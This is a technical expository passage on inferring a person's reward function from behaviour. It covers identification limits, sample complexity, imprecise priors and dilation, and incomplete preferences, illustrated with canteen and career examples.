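An observer also needs to know the demonstrator's environment and his discount factor. She can easily be wrong about the odds in that environment. Suppose she knows that dish A is worth 1 to him and dish C is worth 0. One counter serves B, and another serves A on 70 percent of days and C on the rest. He is indifferent between the counters, so B must be worth 0.7. If she believes that the second counter serves A only 50 percent of the time, she concludes that B is worth 0.5. She would then replace B with A on 60 percent of days and C on the rest,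 which is worth only 0.6 to him.

A wrong discount factor causes similar errors. Suppose a man is indifferent between a biscuit now and a slice of cake two steps later. If his discount factor is 0.7, the slice is worth 1/0.49 = 2.04 biscuits to him. An observer who assumes 0.9 thinks it is worth only 1/0.81 = 1.23. She would give him three biscuits instead of two slices of cake served at the same time, because she values the two slices at 2.47 biscuits when they are worth 4.08 to him. Skalse and Abate find this surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to tell afterwards which one an agent used.

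A smaller error would do less harm in these examples, but not in every case. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny mistake about the dynamics or the discount factor can put the learned reward function at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one, on the scale where 1 means opposite orderings. Suppose an observer judges plans by mistaken odds. Two men can behave identically under the real odds even though their reward functions rank plans in almost opposite orders under hers. She learns the same reward function from both men, so it must be about 0.5 or more from at least one of their true reward functions.

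The proof relies on very large rewards for particular outcomes, as it does when the odds themselves change. A man who cares enormously about having the kitchen to himself may like the trip at even odds and still mostly stay at his desk when the true chance of company is 0.501. An observer who thinks the odds are even would then wrongly conclude that he prefers his desk to the trip at those odds. A limit on the size of rewards would again make small errors less harmful.

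Small errors in the observed policy can have equally large effects in theory. If A is worth 0.01 more than B, a noisy man with a temperature of 1 takes A on 50.25 percent of days. If A is worth 0.01 less, he takes it on 49.75 percent. An observer whose record of his choices is off by half a percentage point could get his preference backwards. Skalse and Abate prove that this happens with every behavioural model in which similar reward functions produce policies with similar probabilities. They add that the proof concerns only reward functions that are almost zero everywhere. Few people are that indifferent, and excluding such reward functions would avoid the worst cases. The errors in dynamics and discounting are more worrying, because they can also mislead an observer about people with strong preferences.

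### What each assumption costs

A helper who is unsure of the behavioural model can keep every reward function that fits under any model she considers plausible. The larger set is more likely to include the true one, but the rule then permits fewer changes. The canteen example shows how much each assumption contributes. The man takes A on 60 percent of days, B on 30 and C on 10, while the colleague who sometimes fetches his lunch brings A 20 percent of the time, B 40 and C 40.

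| Assumption about the man | Range of orderings left | 60, 35, 5 | 20, 80, 0 | 59, 0, 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360 degrees | No | No | No |
| He does at least as well as by choosing at random | 180 degrees | Permitted | No | No |
| He takes a dish more often the more he likes it | 60 degrees | Permitted | Permitted | No |
| His odds grow exponentially with the difference in reward | A single ordering | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

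The second row requires only that 0.6R(A) + 0.3R(B) + 0.1R(C) be at least the average of the three rewards, which simplifies to 8R(A) ≥ R(B) + 7R(C). The colleague may therefore add A only if she takes away B and C in a ratio of 1 to 7. Even bringing him A every day would fail, because he might like B best and be taking A so often by mistake.

Each assumption in the table implies the ones above it, so it cannot be more probable than they are. The man might take B less often than A only because the queue for B is longer, which would make the third row false without affecting the second. Stronger assumptions give narrower but less credible conclusions, a trade-off that the econometrician Charles Manski, who developed much of the theory of partial identification, calls the law of decreasing credibility. Rawat and Rust likewise warn that predictions about new circumstances depend on assumptions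 that are hard to verify. The colleague needs to believe only that the man chooses no worse than chance to bring him A on 60 percent of days, B on 35 percent and C on 5 percent, but she has to trust the exact shape of the noise in his choices to bring him A on 59 percent and C on 41 percent.

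## How fast the set shrinks with finite data

Even if the colleague knows exactly how noisy the man's choices are, no finite record of his lunches strictly excludes a reward function. Under both standard noisy models, he takes every dish with some positive probability, whatever his preferences. A man who likes C best could still take A a hundred days in a row. The earlier canteen result, in which the odds left only one ordering, assumed unlimited data. With a finite record, the colleague has to decide how improbable the record must be under a reward function before she drops it from the set.

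### Choosing an error threshold

A common choice is the 95 percent confidence interval, which contains the true value in about 95 of 100 samples. Suppose the man chooses A over B on 55 of 100 days. The interval for his true share of A is 0.55 ± 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45/100), or 45.2 to 64.8 percent. At a temperature of 1, the log-odds of choosing A equal R(A) − R(B).

| Days with A | Interval for the share of A | Interval for R(A) − R(B) | May A replace B? |
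|---|---|---|---|
| 55 of 100 | 45.2% to 64.8% | −0.19 to 0.61 | No |
| 550 of 1,000 | 51.9% to 58.1% | 0.08 to 0.33 | Yes |

After 100 days some of the remaining reward functions still favour B, so the colleague changes nothing. After 1,000 days they all favour A.

The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of days, so ten times as many days make it about three times narrower. A slight preference therefore takes many days to detect. Excluding an even split takes about 380 days if the man takes A 55 percent of the time, but about 9,600 if he takes it 51 percent of the time.

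Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the same rate for noisy demonstrators in much larger problems, if the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Their measure of error excludes differences between reward functions that don't affect behaviour, so it can fall to zero while those differences remain unresolved. The guarantee also holds when no reward function in the assumed class fits the demonstrator. The estimate then approaches the best fit within that class, so a narrow interval is not evidence that the model is right.

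A stricter threshold makes a wrong conclusion about the man less likely but delays every conclusion. At 99 percent confidence the colleague needs about 660 days instead of 380. If she compares 20 pairs of dishes at 95 percent each, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is 64 percent. To keep the overall risk at 5 percent she could use 99.75 percent intervals, which take about 900 days per pair. She must also decide in advance when to check the data. If she checks after every lunch and acts the first time the interval excludes zero, she will eventually act even if he is indifferent.

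### Locating the boundary for an optimal agent

An optimal demonstrator never chooses a worse action over a better one, so a single choice can exclude some reward functions. To tell which ones, the observer needs to know where each action leads. Suppose one counter serves B, and another serves A on 70 percent of days and C on the rest. If a man who knows these odds always goes to the second counter, B must be worth at most 0.7 to him on a scale where A is worth 1 and C is worth 0.

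An observer who has seen the second counter serve A on 70 of 100 days can place this limit only between 0.61 and 0.79. After 10,000 days with the same share, the range narrows to between 0.691 and 0.709. She now knows the boundary of the true set more precisely, but the set itself has not shrunk, because every value up to 0.7 still explains his choice. If the colleague has been bringing him B, that knowledge determines which mixtures of A and C the colleague may bring instead.

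| Share of A in the new arrangement | After 100 days | After 10,000 days | With exact odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| 75% | No | Permitted | Permitted |
| 65% | No | No | No |

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how many samples it takes to estimate an entire admissible set to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. They measure the error by the Hausdorff distance between the estimated and true sets, which is the largest gap between a reward function in either set and the closest one in the other. The gap between two reward functions is the largest difference between their rewards for any step.

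In their setting, a task has S states, A actions and H steps, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The observer may try any action in any state. Even if she already knows the demonstrator's policy, in some tasks she needs on average at least

(1/1024) · (H³SA/ε²) · (½ ln(1/δ) + S/5)

samples. Each term has its own source:

- SA is the number of state-action pairs, and she must learn where each one leads.
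- 1/ε² is the usual price of precision: half the error takes four times the data.
- H³ combines two effects. An error in the odds at one step can affect the rewards of up to H later steps, which contributes H². The odds may also differ from step to step, so each step needs its own samples, which contributes another H. If the odds stay the same throughout, H³ becomes H² and 1/1024 becomes 1/512.
- ln(1/δ) makes confidence cheap. Cutting the risk of failure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 only doubles this term.
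- S/5 arises because the set contains reward functions that value the possible next states in very different ways. The observer has to learn the whole distribution over next states, since an average that is accurate for one reward function may be wrong for another.

Metelli and colleagues also prove that trying every action equally often is enough, and that the number of samples this takes grows in the same way as the lower bound, apart from logarithmic factors. The two bounds can still be far apart. With ten states, four actions, 12 steps, transition probabilities that are the same at every step, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the lower bound is about 4,800 samples and the upper bound about 600 million. The formulas are therefore a better guide to how the required number of samples grows than to how much data a particular task needs.

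A small Hausdorff distance does not guarantee correct verdicts either. If two dishes differ in reward by less than ε, an error of ε can reverse their order.

Assumptions that make the set smaller can also make it harder to estimate. Suppose a man always chooses the left of two doors. The left door leads to tea 50.1 percent of the time and to coffee otherwise, while the right door leads to each half the time. If his rewards depend only on the drink, he must like tea at least as much as coffee. An observer who estimates the left door's chance of tea at 49.9 percent would conclude that he likes coffee at least as much as tea. Metelli and colleagues construct a similar case in which an arbitrarily small error in the probabilities leaves the estimated and true sets at least 1 apart. If rewards may also depend on the action, a slight liking for the left door explains his choice at either probability,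 so the two sets stay close together.

### Records that leave gaps

Observers often have only a fixed set of records and can't try actions themselves. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, show that even unlimited records may then not be enough to find the admissible set, because they don't include the results of actions that nobody took. They propose instead estimating an inner set of reward functions that explain the demonstrator's behaviour wherever the unrecorded actions might lead, and an outer set of those that explain it for at least one possibility of where those actions lead.

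Suppose the man always takes B and ignores a counter that serves A on some days and C on the others. If that counter serves A with probability p, B must be worth at least p to him. Nobody in the records has used the counter, so p could be anything from 0 to 1. The inner set therefore requires B to be worth at least 1, while the outer set requires only at least 0. Further records of the same people will never close this gap.

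A cautious helper has to use the outer set. With the inner set, she would replace a mixture of 60 percent A and 40 percent C with B, although B might be worth only 0.3. The outer set prevents this replacement, but it also prevents it when B is worth 0.7.

With finite records, the observer also has to estimate the inner and outer sets. Lazzati and colleagues give an algorithm that, with high probability, returns one set that lies inside the true set and one that contains it. This guarantee requires more samples. The inner set is never empty, because it contains the reward function that gives 0 for whatever the demonstrator does and −1 for anything else.

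### Degrees of compatibility

*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) shows that the number of observed choices needed to estimate the whole set grows at least in proportion to the number of states, even if a few known features determine all the rewards and transition probabilities. An expert driver's choice in one traffic situation may not reveal his choice in another, and there are too many situations to observe them all.

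Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace the question of whether a reward function belongs to the set with the question of how well it fits. They measure a reward function's compatibility by the demonstrator's shortfall under it,

max over π of J(π; R) − J(π_E; R).

A shortfall of zero means R is in the admissible set. The algorithm estimates a candidate reward function's shortfall and accepts the candidate if the estimate is below a threshold. With d features, the number of exploratory runs needed grows roughly as H⁵d²/ε² and does not depend on the number of states. With fixed records and no features, the number of runs needed also grows in inverse proportion to the frequency of the rarest recorded step.

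The 2025 version by Lazzati and colleagues extends the framework to demonstrators whose shortfall lies in a known range, and the same rates apply. If the lower end of the range is above zero, the constant reward function is no longer admissible, because no policy can fall short under it. Every remaining reward function then ranks some policy above the demonstrator's, though that policy may differ from one reward function to another.

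A fixed threshold, like the earlier fixed limits on a demonstrator's shortfall, excludes no ordering, because any reward function passes once it is scaled down far enough. The unanimity rule therefore needs a threshold that scales with the difference between the best and worst possible results.

### Priors that never learn

Bayesian methods change the probabilities of reward functions instead of using a threshold to discard some of them. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the updated probabilities, called the posterior distribution, help an observer find policies that work well despite the remaining uncertainty and choose which data to gather next. An observer who cannot justify any single prior may keep a set of priors and update each separately.

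Because J is linear in R, each distribution ranks policies by its average reward function. The unanimity rule can therefore require a change to be no worse under any of these averages and better under at least one. But new evidence now moves the averages without removing any, so their range does not necessarily shrink.

Suppose the man likes a new dish on an unknown share of days. A liked lunch is worth 1 to him, a disliked one −1, and the colleague's alternative is worth 0. She describes her priors by two positive numbers, α and β, which act like imaginary earlier days on which he liked or disliked the dish. After he has liked it on 900 of 1,000 real days, the probability that he will like it tomorrow is

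(α + 900)/(α + β + 1,000).

With α = β = 1, the probability is 0.90. With α = 100 and β = 8,900, it is 0.10. If the set includes every such prior, the probability can still be anything between 0 and 1, so the rule cannot approve the dish. A confidence interval from the same record would run from 0.88 to 0.92.

In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder (2018) argues that this problem, which Peter Walley had noted in a 1991 book, affects almost every belief of a person who admits all priors compatible with having no evidence. He also proves that limiting the priors' initial predictions doesn't solve it. If these predictions start between 0.1 and 0.9, every value in between remains possible after any finite record.

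A limit on the sum α + β makes learning possible, because the sum determines how slowly a prior changes with evidence. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, likewise argues that inertia is not a problem for a large class of sets of priors. With a limit of 100 on the sum, the probability in the example lies between 0.82 and 0.91, and the colleague may serve the dish. The colleague still has to choose the limit without evidence from the man's lunches. Vallinder suggests limiting the ratio of α to β instead, but that ratio determines only the initial prediction, so his own theorem applies to this limit as well.

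### Answers that widen the range

Evidence can even make a set of probabilities wider. Suppose a bet pays 3 if a fair coin X lands heads and costs 1 if it lands tails. Under every prior it is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, so unanimity favours taking it. Someone then flips a second coin, Y, which lands heads with an unknown probability q, and reveals only that the two coins match. The probability that X landed heads is now

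0.5q/(0.5q + 0.5(1 − q)) = q,

so the bet is worth 3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1. Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, this value can be anything from −1 to 3, and the rule no longer permits the bet. If the coins had differed, the value would have been 3 − 4q, which has the same range. Either answer makes the bet unacceptable.

This is called dilation. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that dilation conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a decision.

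A helper can run into the same problem by asking for advice. Suppose a change is worth 3 to a man if he likes company and −1 if he doesn't, and she considers both equally likely. If she didn't ask anyone, she would make the change. Suppose she instead asks an acquaintance of his, whose answer is right with an unknown probability q. The change then has an expected value of 4q − 1 if the acquaintance says the man likes company, and 3 − 4q if the acquaintance says he doesn't. Either could be negative, because q is unknown. If she knew that q was between 0.25 and 0.75, the expected value would be between 0 and 2 after either answer, and she could still make the change.

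A set of reward functions that only loses members cannot dilate. But if she had kept just the two reward functions, without probabilities, the rule would have forbidden the change from the start, because the man who dislikes company would be worse off. Probabilities let her do more before she asks, but she may have to give up some of that freedom when she hears the answer.

*Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that in certain models dilation occurs even as the amount of data grows without limit. An alternative to collecting more data is to change how the priors are updated, and *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) studies rules under which the range can narrow. But *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) points out that a rule is also suspicious if it narrows the range whatever the answer. An observer who knew that any answer would make her more certain would have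 reason to doubt that the certainty came from the answer.

### Measurements on language models

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, measured how uncertainty about a language model's reward function falls. They trained models to avoid toxic text, using an automatic toxicity classifier as the true reward function. They tried to recover this function from pairs of texts, one written by the trained model and one by the same model before training. Their method assumes Bradley-Terry noise and a reward that is a weighted sum of features taken from the model's internal representation of the text. It starts from a single prior for the weights and can process the pairs in five rounds, using each round's posterior as the next round's prior.

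For Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, they compared inference in a single round with inference in five.

| Measure | Single round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Log-determinant of the weights' covariance | −196 | −897 |
| Mutual information for single texts | 0.127 | 0.068 |
| Correct predictions about pairs | 76.0% | 75.2% |

The log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances, so a lower number means a more concentrated posterior. Mutual information measures how much of the uncertainty about whether a text is toxic comes from uncertainty about the weights, and it fell by almost half.

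The large fall in the log-determinant is spread over many weights. This model represents text with 2,048 numbers. If each has one weight, each weight's standard deviation shrinks by about 16 percent on average. Some of the fall may also come from the approximation that Bou and colleagues use. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the same data arrive all at once or in five rounds.

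The later rounds did make a practical difference. When Bou and colleagues trained the original model on the average reward function from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With reward functions from the second round on, its texts were fluent, and toxicity fell about as much as it did in training with the true reward function.

The posterior also helped show where the inferred reward function was unreliable. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to identify the resulting texts. The variance of the inferred reward identified them best, scoring 0.86 to 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average of the inferred reward scored 0.63 to 0.71, and the toxicity classifier scored 0.56 to 0.58.

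They describe the concentration of the posterior as a reduction in non-identifiability. It shows more precisely which weights fit, assuming the reward is a weighted sum of these features and the noise follows Bradley-Terry. It does not exclude reward functions outside this class. If the two texts in every pair match on some combination of features, exact updating leaves the prior uncertainty about that combination unchanged.

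The number of features also matters to a helper who wants unanimity. To approve one proposal at 95 percent confidence, she can require its estimated benefit to be at least 1.96 standard deviations above zero. If she instead requires the proposal to be beneficial under every reward function in the usual ellipsoid containing 95 percent of the posterior probability, then with 2,048 independent weights the estimated benefit must be about 46 standard deviations above zero.

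## When the values themselves are incomplete

Every admissible set so far has reflected the observer's ignorance. The man in the canteen ranked B and C, but the observer did not know how. A person may, however, have no ranking of two options. Even an observer who knew all of that person's preferences would then be left with a set of reward functions, because no single one describes them.

A set of reward functions can represent the observer's uncertainty about which member is the true one, in which case she would like to discard the others. But when the set represents the man's incomplete values, every member is part of the truth, and discarding some of them can make her description of him false.

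### Preferences with gaps

Utility theory usually assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that given any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, called this "perhaps the most questionable" of the theory's axioms. He imagined someone who prefers cocoa to a lottery with a 75 percent chance of coffee and a 25 percent chance of tea. If the chances are reversed, he prefers the lottery. But he may be unwilling to say which chances would make the two equally good, and Aumann doubted that rationality requires him to.

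Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, worked out what such preferences look like. Write p ≽ q if a person likes lottery p at least as much as lottery q. This relation must be transitive, and every lottery must be at least as good as itself. They add two axioms from the standard theory:

- **Independence.** If p ≽ q, this stays true when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportions.
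- **Continuity.** If p₁ ≽ q₁, p₂ ≽ q₂ and so on, and the two sequences of lotteries approach p and q, then p ≽ q.

Suppose the number of possible prizes is finite or, more generally, that the prizes form a compact metric space. Preferences then satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a closed convex set U of continuous utility functions such that

p ≽ q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

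where E_p[u] is the expected utility of p under u.

A policy is a lottery over trajectories. If every function in U is the return under some reward function, the formula is the first condition of the unanimity rule. A strict preference, p ≽ q without q ≽ p, also requires the second condition. Unanimity is a precaution for a helper who does not know the true reward function, but it defines what it means for a person with incomplete values to prefer one policy to another.

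Suppose a man could become a lawyer or a clarinettist, and his values consist of two utility functions and their mixtures.

| Career | Comfort | Calling | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Lawyer, slightly better paid | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Clarinettist | 2 | 8 | 5 |

He prefers the better-paid legal career to the ordinary one because it offers more comfort and is no less of a calling. He has no preference between music and either legal career.

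The independence axiom still settles some choices that involve both professions. Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, describe a puzzle by Caspar Hare that fits this case. One coin toss gives the man the better-paid legal career on heads and a slightly better-paid career in music, worth 3 for comfort and 8 for calling, on tails. Another gives him the ordinary career in music on heads and the ordinary legal career on tails. However the coin lands, he cannot rank the career from the first toss above the one from the second. But on average the first toss is worth 5 for comfort and the second is worth 4, while both are worth 5.5 for calling, so he prefers the first. Hare also argues for taking the improved options.

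### What perfect evidence identifies

The set U is not quite unique. Dubra and colleagues prove that two sets represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same closed convex cone. This cone contains all sums and non-negative multiples of the functions in the set, with any constants added, and the limits of these functions. Perfect evidence about the man's preferences would therefore identify the cone, but not which set generated it.

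An observer can therefore omit the equal mixture, since comfort and calling already generate it, but she needs to list both of those. If she left out calling, he would seem to prefer law to music, and a helper would move him out of the orchestra.

If we keep only the equal mixture, it ranks the better-paid legal career above the ordinary one, which matches the one preference he has among the three careers. But it also ranks music above ordinary law and equal to better-paid law, although he does not prefer music to ordinary law and is not indifferent between music and better-paid law. Dubra and colleagues call a function of this kind an Aumann utility. Maximising it leads to an option such that he prefers no other option to it, but nobody can recover his actual preferences from the function.

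The man's cone spans 169 degrees, measured in the same way as the orderings in the canteen. The observer of the man who always took A was left with 120 degrees, which she could have narrowed by watching him choose between B and C. No further observation can narrow the 169 degrees, because she would find the same range even if she knew him perfectly.

An observer can also be unsure of the values of someone whose values are incomplete. Several cones could then represent his values, and evidence rules them out until only his own is left. Some of his hesitation may come from uncertain beliefs, which *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) distinguishes from indecision about tastes. If he hesitates because he doesn't know whether an orchestra would hire him, learning the odds may help him decide.

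### The small-improvement test

A man who prefers neither a career in law nor one in music might be indifferent between them, or his values might not rank them at all. The philosopher Joseph Raz used these two careers in 1986 to explain the difference. If a slightly better version of the legal career is still not better than the musical one, the two were not equally good, since improving one of two equally good careers would make it the better one.

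For the man's preferences, the test has three premises. He prefers neither law nor music to the other, he prefers better-paid law to ordinary law, and he does not prefer better-paid law to music. If he were indifferent between ordinary law and music, he would also prefer better-paid law to music, which contradicts the third premise. Andersson and Hsieh trace versions of this argument for preferences back to the 1950s.

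Karni and Vierø measure the size of a person's incompleteness by the width of the range of sure amounts of money that the person cannot rank against a lottery. For example, a man might be torn between valuing money in proportion to its amount and in proportion to its square root. An even chance of 100 euros or nothing is worth 50 euros to him on the first view and 25 on the second, so he cannot rank it against any amount in between. His incompleteness for this lottery is therefore 25 euros.

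Eliaz and Ok (2006) argue in *Indifference or indecisiveness* that an observer can tell indifference from indecisiveness by watching what someone chooses. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) explain the criterion in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*: a person is indifferent between two options only if both compare in the same way with every other option. The careers example below follows the pattern of one of their examples.

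| Careers on offer | What he chooses |
|---|---|
| Law, music | Each half the time |
| Better-paid law, music | Each half the time |
| Better-paid law, law | Always better-paid law |
| All three | Better-paid law or music, each half the time |

The standard axiom of revealed preference rules this pattern out. He sometimes chooses ordinary law over music, and sometimes chooses music from all three, so the axiom requires that he sometimes choose ordinary law from all three as well. Eliaz and Ok's weaker axiom requires this only if he sometimes chooses ordinary law over each of the options he picks from all three. Better-paid law is one of those options, and he never chooses ordinary law over it. The pattern is therefore consistent with incomplete preferences, but not with indifference.

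The criterion needs a suitable third option. If the man only ever chose between ordinary law and music, he would count as indifferent. The criterion also depends only on whether he ever chooses an option, not on how often. If he mistakenly took ordinary law over better-paid law once in a thousand times, and sometimes took it from the full menu too, his choices would be consistent with indifference among all three. Ok and Tserenjigmid therefore treat passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for indifference. The standard noisy-choice models give every option some probability of being chosen, so behaviour that follows them always passes.

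### What forced choices hide

If preferences are complete, choosing one option over another shows that a person likes it at least as much. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, points out that this inference is less straightforward without completeness, because a man who must choose will pick something even if he has no preference. Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, finds that behaviour distinguishes indifference from incompleteness in sequences of trades but not in one-off choices. Trading between options he is indifferent to never leaves a man worse off. But if he cannot rank music against either of two law careers, he may trade the better-paid one for music and then music for the ordinary one, ending up with a career he likes less than the one he started with.

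Suppose an observer repeatedly asks a man to choose between a career in law and one in music, and he picks each half the time. Using the Bradley-Terry model, she infers that he values them equally. She knows that he prefers a better-paid law career to the original one, so she concludes that he also prefers it to music. A helper who relied on her conclusion would move him from music to the better-paid law career, although he has no such preference.

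More comparisons would reveal that something is wrong. If he also splits evenly between better-paid law and music, and chooses better-paid law over ordinary law 90 percent of the time, the log odds around the three careers sum to 2.20 instead of zero. With equally many choices for each pair, the best fit puts better-paid law 0.58 above music and ordinary law 0.58 below it, so it predicts a 64 to 36 split where he splits evenly. But the misfit doesn't show that his preferences are incomplete, because the uneven attention in Xing's model could produce the same choices in a man with complete preferences who finds it hard to compare different professions.

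Gambles can mislead an observer in the same way. Suppose Aumann's cocoa drinker values tea at 1 and coffee at 0. He prefers cocoa to a lottery between the two if the chance of tea is below 40 percent, prefers the lottery if it is above 60 percent, and has no preference in between. The observer makes him choose repeatedly and halves the range of possible values for cocoa each time, as in Amin and Singh's method.

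| Chance of tea | Choice | Does he have a preference? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Cocoa | No |
| 75% | Lottery | Yes |
| 62.5% | Lottery | Yes |
| 56.3% | Lottery | No |
| 53.1% | Cocoa | No |
| 54.7% | Lottery | No |

She concludes that cocoa is worth between 0.531 and 0.547. If the arbitrary answers had been different, she could have found almost any value between 0.4 and 0.6 with the same precision. If she replaces his cocoa with a lottery that has a 58 percent chance of tea, she will think she has made him better off.

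One remedy is to let people decline to choose. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) reports an experiment that gave some subjects this option. Most of the subjects who departed from rational choice by deferring were better explained by a model with incomplete preferences than by the standard model. In the incomplete-preferences model, a person chooses an option if it is better than all the others and otherwise defers. But people may also defer because they hope to learn more, so a deferral does not prove that they have no preference.

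*Identifying choice correspondences* found less sign of incomplete preferences in another experiment, where people chose between four paid tasks. Complete preferences explained 40 percent of the observed choices, and allowing for incompleteness explained no more, but indifference was widespread. Paid tasks in a laboratory are probably easier to compare than careers, so this result may have little bearing on larger decisions.

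### Ignorance, vagueness or parity

Philosophers disagree about what the small-improvement test shows. They mostly discuss which option is better, while economists discuss which one a person prefers, but each philosophical view still has consequences for how small the man's set of admissible reward functions could become.

Some hold that one career is better for him, or that the two are exactly equal, and that he can't tell which is the case. A small raise doesn't resolve his uncertainty because he doesn't know how far apart the careers were before it. If they are right, the set reflects his own ignorance as well as the observer's, and it could in principle shrink to a single ordering. Watching him choose would not be enough, because he can't act on a ranking he doesn't know, and he might have to try both careers to learn it.

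Ruth Chang objects to this view in *Hard Choices* with an example. You taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Whipped cream improves the pie, but it still doesn't taste better than the sorbet. You are the authority on what tastes better to you now, so there seems to be no hidden fact to discover. This is convincing for desserts, but a career depends on decades that nobody has lived through yet. Chang replies that we can be practically certain of a judgement without knowing that it is right, as when we decide not to go back and check the kitchen lights. But she adds that higher stakes require more confidence, and the stakes of a career are high.

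John Broome attributes such cases to vagueness. Just as it can be indeterminate whether someone is bald, it can be neither true nor false that law is better than music. A set of complete rankings can represent this, with one ranking for each acceptable way of making "better" precise. Evidence could not narrow the set beyond that, and it might be vague which rankings belong to it. The man could still narrow it by deciding exactly how much comfort counts against calling, without getting any fact wrong. Chang thinks this makes hard choices too easy, since any arbitrary decision would then be rational.

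*The small improvement argument* (2008) argues that the test fails to distinguish incomparability from vagueness. Broome argues that the two cannot coexist. He relies on a "collapsing principle", under which law is better than music if it is false that music is better and not false that law is better. Suppose the lawyer's pay rises gradually from a level at which the careers are incomparable. If the upper limit of incomparability were vague, then at some salary it would be false that music is better and indeterminate whether law is better. But the principle implies that law is better at that salary, which contradicts the indeterminacy, so the limit cannot be vague. Andersson and Hsieh consider Broome's argument weak because philosophers have found many counterexamples to the principle.

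Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, defends a third view, that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par". To show that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity, she imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, gets slightly worse at each step, and ends with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. She argues that a small difference in one respect cannot make comparable artists incomparable, so every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo, is comparable with Mozart. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable", much like the argument that seems to prove that removing grains one at a time never destroys a heap. *Parity and Comparability* raises the concern that Chang's argument may assume what it sets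 out to prove.

In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang argues that giving each option a range of values cannot represent parity. A set of utility functions contains more information than such ranges. In the man's set, the value of ordinary law ranges from 3 to 6 and that of better-paid law from 3 to 7. These ranges overlap, but no function in the set ranks ordinary law higher.

Wlodek Rabinowicz's account of parity does fit a set of reward functions. In his account, one option is better than another if rationality requires us to prefer it, and two are on a par if rationality permits us to prefer either. The set then contains all the permissible preferences, and more evidence about the man would not remove any of them. But Chang believes the man can create a new reason for himself by committing to one of the careers. If he commits to music, the observer may have to discard the functions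 that favour law, because the man has changed.

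## How much change unanimity permits

Any change to the colleague's lunch arrangements adds days of some dishes and removes the same number of days of others. With three dishes, two numbers describe such a change, so it can be drawn as an arrow in a plane. Standardised reward functions for three dishes are arrows in the same plane, because canonicalising makes their rewards sum to zero. The gain from a change is the product of the two arrows' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. A reward function therefore ranks a change above the status quo if the angle is less than 90 degrees, equal to it if the angle is 90 degrees, and below it if the angle is greater.

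Under a single reward function, then, 180 degrees of changes do no harm. A second reward function at an angle θ to the first has its own harmless half of the circle, turned by θ, and the two halves overlap in

180 − θ

degrees. If θ is 60, the unanimity rule permits 120 degrees of changes, and if θ is 170 it permits only 10. The assumptions about the man in the canteen translate as follows.

| What the colleague may assume | Orderings left | Changes permitted |
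|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 360 degrees | None |
| He does at least as well as by choosing at random | 180 degrees | A single direction |
| He always takes A because he likes it best | 120 degrees | 60 degrees |
| He likes A best, then B, then C | 60 degrees | 120 degrees |
| His odds grow exponentially with the difference in reward | A single ordering | 180 degrees |

The man torn between law and music had values spanning 169 degrees, so only 11 degrees of changes are improvements by all of them. The same amount of narrowing increases the permitted changes by a larger proportion when the set is wide. Narrowing it from 170 to 160 degrees doubles the permitted changes, from 10 degrees to 20, while narrowing it from 60 to 50 adds only a twelfth, from 120 to 130.

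### Why the extremes decide

A change that does no harm under two reward functions does none under any mixture of them, so only the reward functions at the two ends of the range determine which changes are permitted. Suppose the man who always takes A says that he likes one of the other dishes nearly as much, or at least that it is closer to A than to the third dish, but doesn't say which one. This excludes the middle 60 degrees of the 120, half of the remaining orderings. The colleague can still make exactly the same changes as before, because B may still be as good as A, and so may C. If he adds that he meant B, only 30 degrees of orderings remain, and the permitted changes grow from 60 degrees to 150.

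Volume is also misleading because the set of reward functions can shrink without changing any policy's worst-case return. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that chooses between two actions, each with a reward anywhere from 0 to 1. Both actions lead to the same next state, so shaping adds the same amount to both, and only the difference between the rewards affects the ordering. Keeping one reward function for each difference shrinks the set from a square to a line, which has no area. They prove that every policy's worst-case return stays the same, provided that shaping doesn't change the value of the starting state. A helper who compares policies with a status quo doesn't need this condition. The smaller set did make the worst reward function easier to search for, and their agents reached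 higher returns in fewer training steps.

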